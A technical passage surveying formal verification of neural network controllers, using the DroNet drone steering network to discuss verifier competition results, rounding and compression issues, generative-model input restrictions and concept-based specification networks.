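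Even local properties of large networks were hard to verify at the time. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* reports that Neurify spent an average of about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) on each property of the larger DAVE driving network, then returned "unknown". The paper proposes simplifying the network instead of improving the verifier. An engineer removes layers or neurons, then trains the smaller network to imitate the original.

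| Version of DAVE | Neurons | Average time per property | Mean squared difference from the original's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 20,000 s, answer unknown | 0 |
| Several layers removed | 74,045 | 5,000 s | 0.008 |
| Six layers removed | 161 | 30 s | 0.062 |

The middle version has only 10% fewer neurons but took a quarter of the time. Depth probably explains much of this difference, because every layer loosens the bounds. The same paper simplifies DroNet by removing three layers, as well as the skip connections in its residual blocks. Any proof then applies only to the simplified network, so the drone has to fly with that one.

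Attacks found images that violate each of the ten DroNet rules, so no verifier could have proved that any of the rules holds.

### Proving the rule near real images

A rule that fails somewhere in the pixel cube can still hold in smaller regions. The obvious candidates are the neighbourhoods of real camera frames. For a frame x₀ and a small distance ε, the local version of the central rule is

for all x with every pixel within ε of x₀: if N(x)_P ≤ 0.1 then −5° ≤ N(x)_S ≤ 5°

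The reduction keeps the same suffix, but its prefix now maps the unit cube to this neighbourhood instead of to all images.

Many of these local proofs would reveal little about the connection between risk and steering. If DroNet outputs p = 0.8 for the original frame, the verifier only has to show that p stays above 0.1 nearby, regardless of the steering. On a straight, empty road, it may only have to show that the steering stays gentle. The connection matters only for frames where both outputs come close to their limits.

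The neighbourhoods are also tiny compared with the changes a moving drone sees. Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a set of test problems about recognising indoor objects while the camera moves. Typical movements are 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at one metre per second and processing 20 frames per second moves 5 centimetres between frames, 5,000 times as far. Proofs around two consecutive frames would therefore leave nearly all the images between them unchecked.

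Checking many frames also takes time. A ten-minute flight produces 12,000 frames at that rate. At 100 seconds per frame, the time limit in several of the competition's image problems, checking them could take one machine two weeks. Proofs over generated images avoid part of this problem because a few latent numbers can describe a much wider variety of scenes.

### From DNNV to a common format

In 2021, engineers often could not give a verifier their rule and network because each tool had its own file format. Neurify's rules were part of its program code, so adding a new kind of rule meant rewriting and recompiling the verifier. Shriver and colleagues developed DNNV to solve this problem. It translated a single description into the formats of 13 verifiers. Its documentation uses the central DroNet rule as its example.

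DNNV also simplified networks without changing their outputs. Many image networks include batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers passing between layers. Some verifiers could not handle it. A convolutional layer followed by a shift and a rescaling is equivalent to one convolutional layer with different weights, so DNNV merged batch normalisation into the convolutional layer before it. Such simplifications helped raise the share of usable pairs of verifiers and test problems from 30% to 74%, as described earlier.

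A common standard has since replaced much of this work. The competition requires networks in ONNX, a widely used file format, and properties in VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, so each developer wrote a separate reader and the tools accepted slightly different files. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0, which has a formal grammar, in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. In the 2026 competition, every set of problems in the main track came in both versions.

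Current tools also accept properties with "or" directly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that a problem can combine "and" and "or" conditions on both inputs and outputs. Even ordinary robustness needs "or", because a violation means the second class wins, or the third, and so on. The central DroNet rule therefore no longer needs a suffix for a verifier to accept it.

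The idea behind the suffix is still useful when the specification format cannot express a requirement. In one set of 2026 problems, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the requirements involve squares, sines and cosines. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express these, so the designers added layers to the network that calculate how far each requirement is violated. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems. The same approach could express a direct cap on DroNet's sideways speed.

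Agate, a new verifier that Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, also uses property reduction. The earlier tool, DNNF, took part in 2021 but could only search for counterexamples, as Bak and colleagues note. Agate combines all the disjuncts into one network, then runs an attack and a simple interval-based proof method in parallel. It proved 254 properties but came last with a score of 0, mainly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

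### What current verifiers can prove

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track of the 2026 competition, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT, which had been second in 2025, came fourth.

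Verification of small networks has become much faster. Some of the 186 ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets of image problems. DroNet, for comparison, has about 320,000 weights and biases and 40,000 inputs.

| Networks | Weights and biases | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
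|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual classifiers, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual classifier, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Indoor object classifiers, MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small version of YOLO, an object detector | Not comparable | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
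| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property, covering changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all of them. It left more than a third of the vision transformer problems unsolved, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers combine their inputs through multiplication and softmax functions, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLUs are.

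The share of problems solved also depends on how the designers chose them. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, they removed images that a simple bound could already verify, so the table makes those networks look harder to verify than they are on a typical image. The YOLO problems are closest in form to the DroNet rule. They require at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence, which combines several outputs with "or".

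Proving that no violation exists remains much harder than finding one. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, runs PGD and then calculates linear bounds without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. An advanced verifier therefore helps most when the property is true.

Networks can also be trained to make proofs easier, though this usually lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way. One correctly classified 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0% of them. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were only 57.2% and 35.5%. DroNet had no such training, so many local properties that allow changes this large would probably be false.

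### DroNet and the networks that now drive vehicles

None of the 30 problem sets in 2026 includes DroNet or any other network that steers directly from camera pixels. One set contains an image-based controller for taxiing aircraft, but the designers joined it to an image generator, which leaves only four inputs. Luo and Liu also observe that few studies of whole control systems handle camera images directly.

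The competition therefore gives only indirect evidence about DroNet. Current verifiers support its residual blocks and sigmoid, and they have proved properties of networks with more weights and inputs. They could probably prove a local version of the central rule for many frames, if the permitted changes are small enough. A rule about all images is harder to prove, and the VGG-16 results don't suggest that verifiers can do it, because those properties cover only images close to chosen ones.

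Verifiers have improved quickly, but the networks that people want to use for driving have grown faster, and those in newer vehicles are much further from what verifiers can handle. OpenPilot's supercombo has 356 operations and takes two camera images and a memory of its earlier state as input. A proof would have to cover every memory that could accompany the images. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a driving model published in 2025, has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16 and 130,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the table. The second comparison is more relevant because Alpamayo-R1 is also built from transformers.

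### When a proved network still misbehaves

A proof may not protect a drone if the verifier has a bug. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 penalties for the verifier NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These include penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong answers. Eight of NeuralSAT's penalties and the one for α,β-CROWN came from SoundnessBench, a set of problems with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks.

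Without known answers, a wrong proof can go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the results cannot rule out a bug because the designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere. Running two verifiers built on different methods is a sensible precaution.

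A correct proof may also not hold for the arithmetic the drone uses. Suppose someone adds 0.5(1 − c) to DroNet's steering value, where c = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is the sum from the earlier rounding example. In exact arithmetic c is 1 and this adds 0, so a verifier can correctly prove that the steering stays gentle. On the drone, c can come out as 0, which adds 0.5 to the steering value, a turn of 45 degrees. A verifier that used the drone's precision and order of operations would catch this, but one that subtracted the two large numbers first would get 1 and miss the error.

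If a network hasn't been deliberately sabotaged, the verifier's lower bound on S shows how much rounding error the proof can tolerate. If S is at least 0.5, an error of 0.00001 can't create a violation, but if the bound is only 0.0000001, the same error might. An engineer can add a margin by proving a slightly stricter rule, such as a limit of 4.9 degrees whenever p is at most 0.101. The margin has to exceed the largest rounding error on the drone's own hardware, and it doesn't protect against sabotage.

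Verifiers can account for rounding in their own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs, which most tools need for large networks.

The competition has faced the same problem. Its earlier rules accepted a counterexample that missed the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation, and both could be right. Since 2026, the counterexample's input has had to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses its limits by up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that returned "holds". In DroNet's units, 0.0001 is about a hundredth of a degree of steering. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results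 very close to a limit still depend on the software that runs the network.

Larger differences arise when engineers compress a network for a small drone, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. The compressed network is a different function, so a proof about the original does not cover it. Engineers can either verify the compressed version or use the joined network described earlier to prove a bound on the difference between the two versions. If the original steers within 4 degrees throughout a region and the versions differ by at most 1 degree, the compressed one steers within 5. The central rule also needs a margin on p, because compression could lower p from 0.12 to 0.09, and a limit that did not apply before would then apply to a sharp turn.

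## Limiting the check to realistic images

The images that break the ten DroNet rules look like random noise. PGD can change each of the 40,000 pixels separately, and almost no combination of pixel values looks like a scene. A drone's camera will practically never record such an image in normal flight. The training images contained nothing similar, so training never determined what DroNet should output for this kind of image.

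Violations found on noise images still have some value. A loose cable or deliberate interference can fill the camera signal with noise, and a drone that then turns sharply while reporting low risk is dangerous. But an engineer who wants to check behavior in ordinary flights has to exclude noise images, and limits on individual pixels can't do that.

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model to limit the check to realistic images. The model turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image that resembles its training images. The search then runs over latent vectors instead of pixels.

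### Putting an image generator in front of the controller

One kind of generative model is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a small cloud of possible latent vectors, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that cloud. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · (mismatch between the clouds and a standard Gaussian)

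where β is a constant that sets the balance. In a standard Gaussian, each number varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Because of the second term, random vectors drawn from this distribution mostly decode into plausible new images, and the encoder is no longer needed.

The other kind is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images from random vectors and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training improves both until the generated images are hard to distinguish from photographs. Toledo and colleagues note that GANs usually produce sharper images than VAEs but capture less of the variety in the training data.

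The decoder or generator, D, goes in front of the controller as a prefix network. With 512 latent numbers, the central DroNet rule becomes

for all z in [−c, c]⁵¹²: if N(D(z))_P ≤ 0.1 then −5° ≤ N(D(z))_S ≤ 5°

where c limits the size of each latent number. The suffix stays the same. PGD now adjusts 512 numbers instead of 40,000, and its gradient passes back through the controller and then through D. If it finds a z that breaks the rule, D(z) is the image that the engineer looks at.

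### The clothing experiment

Toledo and colleagues first tried this on a small classifier for FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothes and shoes. They wrote 20 properties about which classes should get similar scores. One requires that whenever the classifier chooses "sneaker", the sneaker score is closer to the sandal score than to the shirt score. Half of the properties apply only when the classifier chooses a particular class, and the rest apply to every image.

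Their VAE was tiny, with two latent numbers and a decoder with one hidden layer of 24 neurons, so that the verifiers could handle it. They even replaced the sigmoid at the end of the decoder with a straight line that rises from 0 to 1 between −2 and 2, because two ReLUs can compute that exactly. Four attacks and three verifiers each ran five times on every property, with c = 3 and an hour per run. The appendix gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which each tool found a violation:

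| Tool | Type | All pixel arrays | Generated images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Attack | 85 | 71 |
| DeepFool | Attack | 74 | 56 |
| BIM | Attack | 73 | 53 |
| FGSM | Attack | 71 | 48 |
| nnenum | Verifier | 61 | 64 |
| Neurify | Verifier | 59 | 7 |
| VeriNet | Verifier | 49 | 2 |

The attacks found somewhat fewer violations, as expected in a smaller set of images. Nnenum found slightly more, but it crashed in only 11 runs with the decoder, compared with 39 without it. Neurify and VeriNet ran out of time in almost every run with the decoder, although the problem had only two inputs. With so few inputs, an engineer could test several hundred thousand latent vectors on a fine grid, which would miss few violations but could not prove that there are none.

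The paper reports that nnenum also proved 25 problems that no tool could prove over all pixel arrays. Since there were only 20 properties, this must be a count of runs. But the appendix lists those 25 runs as "unknown" and none as proved. If the proofs are genuine, they show that a property can hold on generated images when it can't be proved over all pixel arrays, but they cover only the images that a 24-neuron decoder can generate.

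### Measuring how realistic an image is

With the decoder, many of the counterexamples resembled boots, trousers or sandals. To put a number on this, Toledo and colleagues trained a second, larger VAE as a reference. They passed each counterexample through it 100 times and averaged the similarity between the counterexample and its reconstructions:

score(x) = (1/100) · Σ SSIM(V(x), x)

V is the reference VAE, whose output varies from run to run because the encoder's result is random. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and is 1 if they are identical. A VAE trained on clothes should be able to redraw a shoe but not noise.

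The median score was below 0.1 for counterexamples found without the decoder and above 0.6 for those found with it. This large difference agrees with how the images look. But the score measures how easily one trained network, the reference VAE, can redraw an image, which is not quite the same as realism. Counterexamples found with the decoder tended to score higher than the median real test picture. They can't be more realistic than real pictures, so the score probably rewards plain, smooth images. A real photograph of something unusual would score badly, since the reference VAE was trained on few images like it.

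The choice of generative model also changes the results. Toledo and colleagues trained 90 more VAEs of different sizes and ran PGD with each. Among the VAEs with eight latent numbers, the median score was 0.58 for decoders with one hidden layer and 0.79 for those with four, but PGD found fewer violations with the deeper decoders. With one of these VAEs, PGD found violations in 25 of 100 runs at c = 0.25 and in 95 at c = 1.25. The cube at c = 0.25 contains only about two millionths of the latent distribution, so some violations lie very close to the distribution's centre, among the images that are most ordinary under the VAE.

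### DroNet with two image models

For DroNet, Toledo and colleagues trained a larger VAE and a GAN on the drone's training images, each with 512 latent dimensions. They ran only PGD, because the networks were too large for the verifiers. With five runs for each of ten rules, PGD could find at most 50 violations.

| Images searched | Violations in 50 runs | Rules violated | Median time to find one |
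|---|---|---|---|
| All pixel arrays | 50 | 10 of 10 | 321 s |
| VAE images | 28 | 6 of 10 | 146 s |
| GAN images | 9 | 2 of 10 | 259 s |

Counterexamples found without a generative model had similarity scores of at most 0.11, while those found with one scored at least 0.42. The VAE's counterexamples are blurred but show roads, trees and horizons. The GAN's have sharper lines but fewer recognisable parts of a road.

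With the VAE, PGD broke six rules in nearly every run and never broke the other four, so randomness in the attack explains little of the difference between rules. Failing to break those four doesn't prove that they hold on street scenes. At least four rules failed on VAE images but never on GAN images, even though both models were trained on the same photographs. Either the GAN cannot generate the scenes that break these rules, or the blur in the VAE's images causes some of the failures.

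### How much of the latent distribution a cube covers

Toledo and colleagues write that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is the probability that a single Gaussian variable lies within 5 standard deviations of its mean. For a whole latent vector, the fraction covered depends on the vector's dimension and the shape of the region.

A cube requires every number to lie between −c and c. The numbers are independent, so the cube's share is the share for one number raised to the power d, where d is the number of latent numbers. For c = 3 the share for one number is 99.73%, which gives

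d = 2: 0.9973² ≈ 99.5%

d = 512: 0.9973⁵¹² ≈ 25%

Each number rarely exceeds 3, but among 512 of them at least one usually does.

A ball instead limits the length of the vector, √(z₁² + … + z_d²). *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) points out that the length of a Gaussian vector follows a chi distribution. For 512 numbers, its mean is about 22.6 and its standard deviation is about 0.7. Nearly all latent vectors therefore lie in a thin shell far from the centre, and a ball of radius 5 contains almost none of them.

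| Latent numbers | Cube, c = 3 | Cube, c = 5 | Ball, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.73% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.46% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 99.9995% | 99.8% |
| 512 | 25% | 99.97% | about 3 × 10⁻²³⁰ % |

Toledo and colleagues give their figure for the ball, but it is badly wrong for a ball in 512 dimensions. Their tools search the cube, which with c = 5 still contains 99.97% of the latent distribution. They used c = 3 for the clothing experiment, which was a good choice because the latent space had only two dimensions. They don't give a value for DroNet. If they kept c = 3, the search left out three quarters of the latent distribution.

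A cube also includes many points far from any the decoder was trained on. A point chosen at random from the 512-dimensional cube with c = 5 typically has a length of about 65, nearly three times that of a typical latent vector, and the corners are 113 from the centre. Random restarts begin at points like these, where the decoder may produce meaningless images. An engineer can check for this by computing the length of each counterexample's latent vector. Only 1% of Gaussian vectors are longer than about 24.3, so a length of 60 means that the image comes from a part of the latent space not used in training.

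### Latent coverage and real scenes

The check covers 99.97% of the latent distribution, which describes the random numbers fed into the decoder. The share of scenes a drone will meet that are covered may differ, because it also depends on how well the decoder's images match the world. None of the studies discussed here measures how many rare hazards such decoders leave out.

VAE decoders probably leave out many realistic images. Suppose an overhead wire one pixel wide crosses a 200 by 200 image and differs from the sky by 0.3 in brightness. It covers 0.5% of the pixels, so a decoder that leaves it out adds only 0.00045 to the mean squared error of that image. If wires appear in one training image in a thousand, the average error hardly changes, so training does little to correct the omission, even though flying into the wire could destroy the drone.

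Training the generative model on the controller's own training images, as Toledo and colleagues did, makes this problem worse. If a hazard is missing from those images, the controller has never learned to deal with it, and the generative model never produces it for the check. The check therefore tends to skip the scenes in which the controller is most likely to fail.

Even for ordinary scenes, the decoder rarely reproduces a camera image exactly, so a proof over generated images doesn't strictly apply to any real one. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) explicitly assume that the controller's outputs on a real image and on its reconstruction differ by at most a small amount ε, and they aim for about 1% of the output. An engineer could measure this gap for DroNet on recorded flights, including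 photographs of known hazards. If the steering never differs by more than 1 degree, proving a limit of 4 degrees on generated images supports a limit of 5 degrees on similar real ones, provided the reported risk has a margin too. Because the gap is measured rather than proved, it could be larger in a new scene.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that a guarantee of this kind is only as good as the generative model, but says failed proofs are still useful in practice. An engineer can look at the counterexample to tell whether the controller or the generative model is at fault, and a badly generated image shows where the model needs more training data. This helps only with images the model generates badly, because a hazard it never generates produces no counterexample.

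### Choosing how typical the images should be

Abu Zaid and colleagues replace the VAE with a flow model, a network that can run in both directions. It turns a latent vector into an image when run forwards, and recovers a latent vector for every image when run backwards. The model can also calculate the likelihood of any image under the distribution it has learned.

The flow's layers are restricted so that it stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor everywhere. The likelihood of an image is therefore the likelihood of its latent vector multiplied by a constant, and ranking images by likelihood gives the same order as ranking their latent vectors. The 1% of images that the model rates most likely correspond exactly to a ball around the centre of the latent space, and changing the ball's radius gives any other percentage. This avoids having to guess c.

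The shape of the ball depends on the distribution chosen for the latent numbers. A Gaussian gives a round ball, which verifiers can't express with linear inequalities. Abu Zaid and colleagues mostly use a Laplace distribution, whose ball has flat sides. A distribution that gave a cube would suit the reduction best, since the cube would contain the chosen share without any extra corners. They report, however, that such a distribution made the model harder to fit to the images in early experiments.

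They tested the method on handwritten digits of 10 by 10 pixels, requiring a classifier to be confident whenever it labelled an image "7" or "8". Counterexamples drawn from all possible pixel arrays were noise, while those drawn from the most typical 1% were recognisable digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found the same contrast when it restricted the inputs with an autoencoder, but an autoencoder doesn't give comparable control over how typical the images are.

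A flow can also select unusual images. Abu Zaid and colleagues searched the 9% of images between the most typical 90% and the least typical 1%, and found oddly drawn digits that the classifier labelled with too much confidence. For a drone, one could search the same way for strange scenes with a low reported risk, which may be more useful than checking the most typical scenes.

The main drawback of a flow is that it needs as many latent numbers as the image has pixels, so DroNet's latent vectors would have 40,000 numbers instead of 512. The counterexamples would look better, but a verifier would have to handle as many inputs as before, plus the layers of the flow.

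### Starting from a real image instead

Checking only small changes to real photographs avoids having to trust a generative model. However, the check covers only a tiny region around each photograph, and the pixels in a camera image don't usually change independently. Changes in sunlight, lens shake and drone movement affect the whole image together.

Brightness is the simplest case, because we can represent a change in it by multiplying every pixel by one number, t. In the two-pixel camera example, the turn score is the difference between the pixels. Suppose that for the image (0.8, 0.6), this score must stay below 0.3 when the brightness varies by up to 20% either way.

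- With a single factor t between 0.8 and 1.2, the score is 0.2t. It stays between 0.16 and 0.24, so the requirement holds.
- With a separate 20% range for each pixel, the region includes (0.96, 0.48), which has a score of 0.48, so the requirement fails.

The failure comes from an image in which one pixel got brighter and the other darker, which a change in overall brightness can't produce. A prefix with t as its only input avoids this failure, and for DroNet it would also cut the inputs from 40,000 to one. Fog, unlike rain and snow, can be approximated with a similarly short formula that blends each pixel towards grey. The amount of blending depends on the distance to whatever the pixel shows, so the prefix would need a depth map.

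Camera movement is harder, because objects shift across the image and cover one another. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers of the MetaRoom problems took a dense three-dimensional scan of a room, computed the image from each camera position within the permitted movement, and recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel. The verifier then checks the box formed by those limits. This makes the problem easy to state, but the box allows each pixel to vary separately, so it has the same fault as the second brightness check. A proof is still valid for the real movement, but a violation may be an image that mixes several views and that no camera position produces. That could be true of some of the six violations that α,β-CROWN found. A network that computed the pixels from the camera's position would remove this doubt.

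### Generated images in recent verification work

Parameshwaran and Wang combine a decoder with changes in lighting and blur. They trained two steering networks and a VAE with eight latent variables on 80 by 64 grayscale images from a simulated track. For each range of steering, they drew a flat-sided region around the latent vectors of the images in that range. They then set five requirements, one of which was that the controller steer right on every image generated from the right-turn region. α,β-CROWN proved each requirement for both networks in under a second.

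They then retrained the VAE with altered images. Of 50 checks with changed brightness or motion blur, 45 succeeded. ResNet18, the larger network, passed everything until the brightness could vary by 50%, when it failed two of five requirements. NvidiaNet, the smaller one, failed one requirement with brightness changes of only 20%. Checking two of the brightness requirements took well under a second with the VAE, compared with 3 to 5 seconds directly on pixels. This is a modest speedup, given that the inputs fell from 5,120 to eight.

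These are real proofs about camera-based steering, but their scope is narrow. The images come from one track and show little besides lane markings. The regions use only latent vectors within two standard deviations of their centre, and in eight dimensions a ball of that radius contains just 14% of a Gaussian's probability mass. The formal definition is also partly circular, since it assigns an image to the right-turn region if the controller itself steers right on it. If a controller wrongly steered right on a left-hand bend, the definition would place that image in the right-turn region, and the controller could pass the check.

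The 2026 verification competition included three sets of problems with an image generator in front. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results.

| Problem | Inputs left free | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing: does the controller stay close to a simple linear rule? | 2 for position and heading, 2 latent | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits: does the class survive slanting? | A latent vector for the slant | 64 | 8 | 0 |
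| Car ahead: does the picture show the requested distance? | 1 for distance, 4 latent | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Verifiers can evidently handle a generator when few inputs remain and the images are small. In the car problems, the generator draws a car at a requested distance in an image of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate differed from the requested distance by more than the permitted amount in 12 of the 20 solved problems, even though each problem covers only a small range of distances and surroundings. Either network could be wrong, and the designers may have picked difficult cases. But if the generator is wrong, a proof about "cars 20 metres ahead" would apply to images of cars at some other distance.

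### Whether a counterexample is a real failure

A network can violate local robustness on a realistic image without giving a wrong answer. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for small changes to real pictures in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. If a few altered pixels make a sloppy 0 look like a 6, a classifier that answers "6" violates local robustness, but an expert would not call that answer a mistake.

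They collected counterexamples from α,β-CROWN for classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. No expert could label thousands of images, so they had other classifiers vote, 9 for the digits and 13 for the photographs, and accepted a label if about 30% of the voters chose it. By this test, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) were not real failures. The paper's headline figures, 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, each match only one network and setting.

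A later check of the vote by hand for those two cases found that 79 of the 695 counterexamples for digits were not real failures. That is 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. For photographs, 35 of 615 (5.7%) were not real failures. The vote had therefore missed many of the doubtful cases. When the property was changed to permit any label that the voters accepted for the original picture, the share of false counterexamples among the digits fell to 3.2%, but the number of pictures proved robust rose only from 294 to 307.

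So roughly nine in ten of these digit counterexamples were real mistakes. The result doesn't carry over to DroNet's rules, because Afzal and colleagues started from pictures with a known correct label, whereas a generated street has no recorded steering angle. If the street is empty and bends sharply, a low collision probability and a 20-degree turn may both be right, in which case the rule is wrong. This judgement is possible only for realistic images, because noise has no correct steering angle. Toledo and colleagues judged the DroNet images only by eye and by similarity score, and left a study with other people for later.

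## Trained auxiliary networks that recognise what is in the image

The central DroNet rule forbids a sharp turn at low reported risk p even on an empty bend, and allows the drone to fly straight at a wall if p stays low. Better rules would refer to what is in the picture:

- If the road bends sharply to the right, the controller must not steer left.
- If an obstacle is close ahead, p must be above 0.1.

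No formula over pixels can state these conditions, but a trained auxiliary network can supply them. It learns from labelled images to recognise, for example, a nearby obstacle, and the rule then uses its output. If g(x) is the network's score for an image, with 0 or more meaning "obstacle", the second rule becomes

for all x: if g(x) ≥ 0 then N(x)_P > 0.1

The reduction can handle this rule once both networks receive the same image. The suffix computes ReLU(−g) + ReLU(p − 0.1), which is 0 exactly when g detects an obstacle and p is at most 0.1.

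The suffix's weights follow from the rule, but g is trained on data, so it can miss a wall or mistake a shadow for one. A proof is therefore exact about g's output, but what it implies about obstacles is only as reliable as g.

### Reading the driving network's own neurons

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. Audi used it as a backup for a conventional system that first identifies objects and lane markings.

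Their auxiliary network is called an input property characterizer. The method has four steps:

1. People label images according to whether they show, for example, a road that bends strongly to the right.
2. Engineers train a small classifier on these labels. Its input is not the image but the values of the neurons in one of the driving network's last layers.
3. A verifier looks for neuron values that make the classifier output "yes" while the driving network's output is unacceptable, such as steering far to the left.
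4. If there are no such values, no image can cause this combination, because every image produces some set of values in that layer.

The verifier only has to analyse the classifier and the driving network's remaining layers. It can ignore the pixels and all the earlier layers, which hold most of the neurons.

The method needs limits on the neuron values. Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons, n₁ and n₂, the steering value is n₁ − n₂, with positive values to the right, and the characterizer outputs "yes" when n₁ is at least 0.6. If n₂ can be any number, the steering can go arbitrarily far left even when the output is "yes". If both neuron values stay between 0 and 1, a "yes" guarantees a steering value of at least 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. This rules out a strong left turn of −0.5 but not driving straight on, since n₁ = n₂ = 0.7 gives a "yes" and a steering value of 0.

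A verifier can calculate safe limits on each neuron from the range of pixel values, but these limits also allow for noise images and are usually too wide. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training images. The proof then holds only while the neurons stay within those ranges, so software in the car has to check them on every image and raise a warning if one falls outside. Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded how much the values of neighbouring neurons differed, because separate ranges were too loose. In the toy example, if n₂ never exceeded n₁ by more than 0.2, the limit on left steering would tighten from −0.4 to −0.2.

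Using images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspected that the network itself was the cause. Another possible cause is that the recorded ranges may, as in the toy example, include combinations of neuron values that no image produces. An engineer can't easily tell which explanation is right, because a counterexample here is a list of neuron values, not an image.

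Characterizers failed for some conditions. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to recognise traffic in the neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain that a network which turns a large image into a few numbers tends to discard information irrelevant to its output before the last layers. This seriously limits the method's use in safety work, because if a driving network ignores a hazard, its last layers may contain no information about it for the characterizer to detect.

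### Separate specification networks

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* avoids this problem by using an auxiliary network that reads the image itself. The paper calls it a specification network. Its main example concerns a controller f and a stop-sign detector g:

for all x: if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate"

The paper recommends training g on different data than f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. It also suggests that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish specification networks for manufacturers to test against.

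The experiments were much simpler than the stop-sign example. They used small classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, with a limit of 30 minutes per task on a laptop.

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises a given class, f outputs that class | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout | All proved |
| If the image resembles the training data, f is confident | 1,000 | All violated | All violated |
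| Two networks give nearly the same output | 50 | All violated | All violated |

Only the top row uses a network that recognises what is in the picture, so the positive evidence consists of 50 proofs. They cover 16-by-16-pixel images, classifiers with three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and specification networks with three hidden layers of five. The paper suggests that these properties held because of the low resolution. It would also be worth checking whether each specification network ever outputs "yes", since a proof could otherwise be vacuous.

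With a separate network, the verifier has to analyse both networks in full, starting from the pixels. For DroNet, that would mean adding a second image network to one that is already hard to verify. The property itself can now be written in VNN-LIB, because version 2.0 lifted the restriction to a single network, which *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) had criticised.

### Rules made of simpler concepts

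A stop sign is red and octagonal, and a network trained to recognise stop signs probably represents both features somewhere in its layers. *Attack logics, not outputs* proposes to read such concepts from the network and use them in rules like

red and octagonal → stop sign

In general, a concept-based property is a list of such implications, all of which must hold. The left side of each joins concepts with "and", the right side joins the network's ordinary outputs with "or", and either side can include "not".

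Each concept gets one extra output neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the values in a hidden layer and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers train only the new weights and leave the rest of the network unchanged. They can attach the neuron to an early layer, which helps with simple features such as colour, because later layers may retain less information about them. Adding these neurons increases the verifier's work far less than adding a separate specification network.

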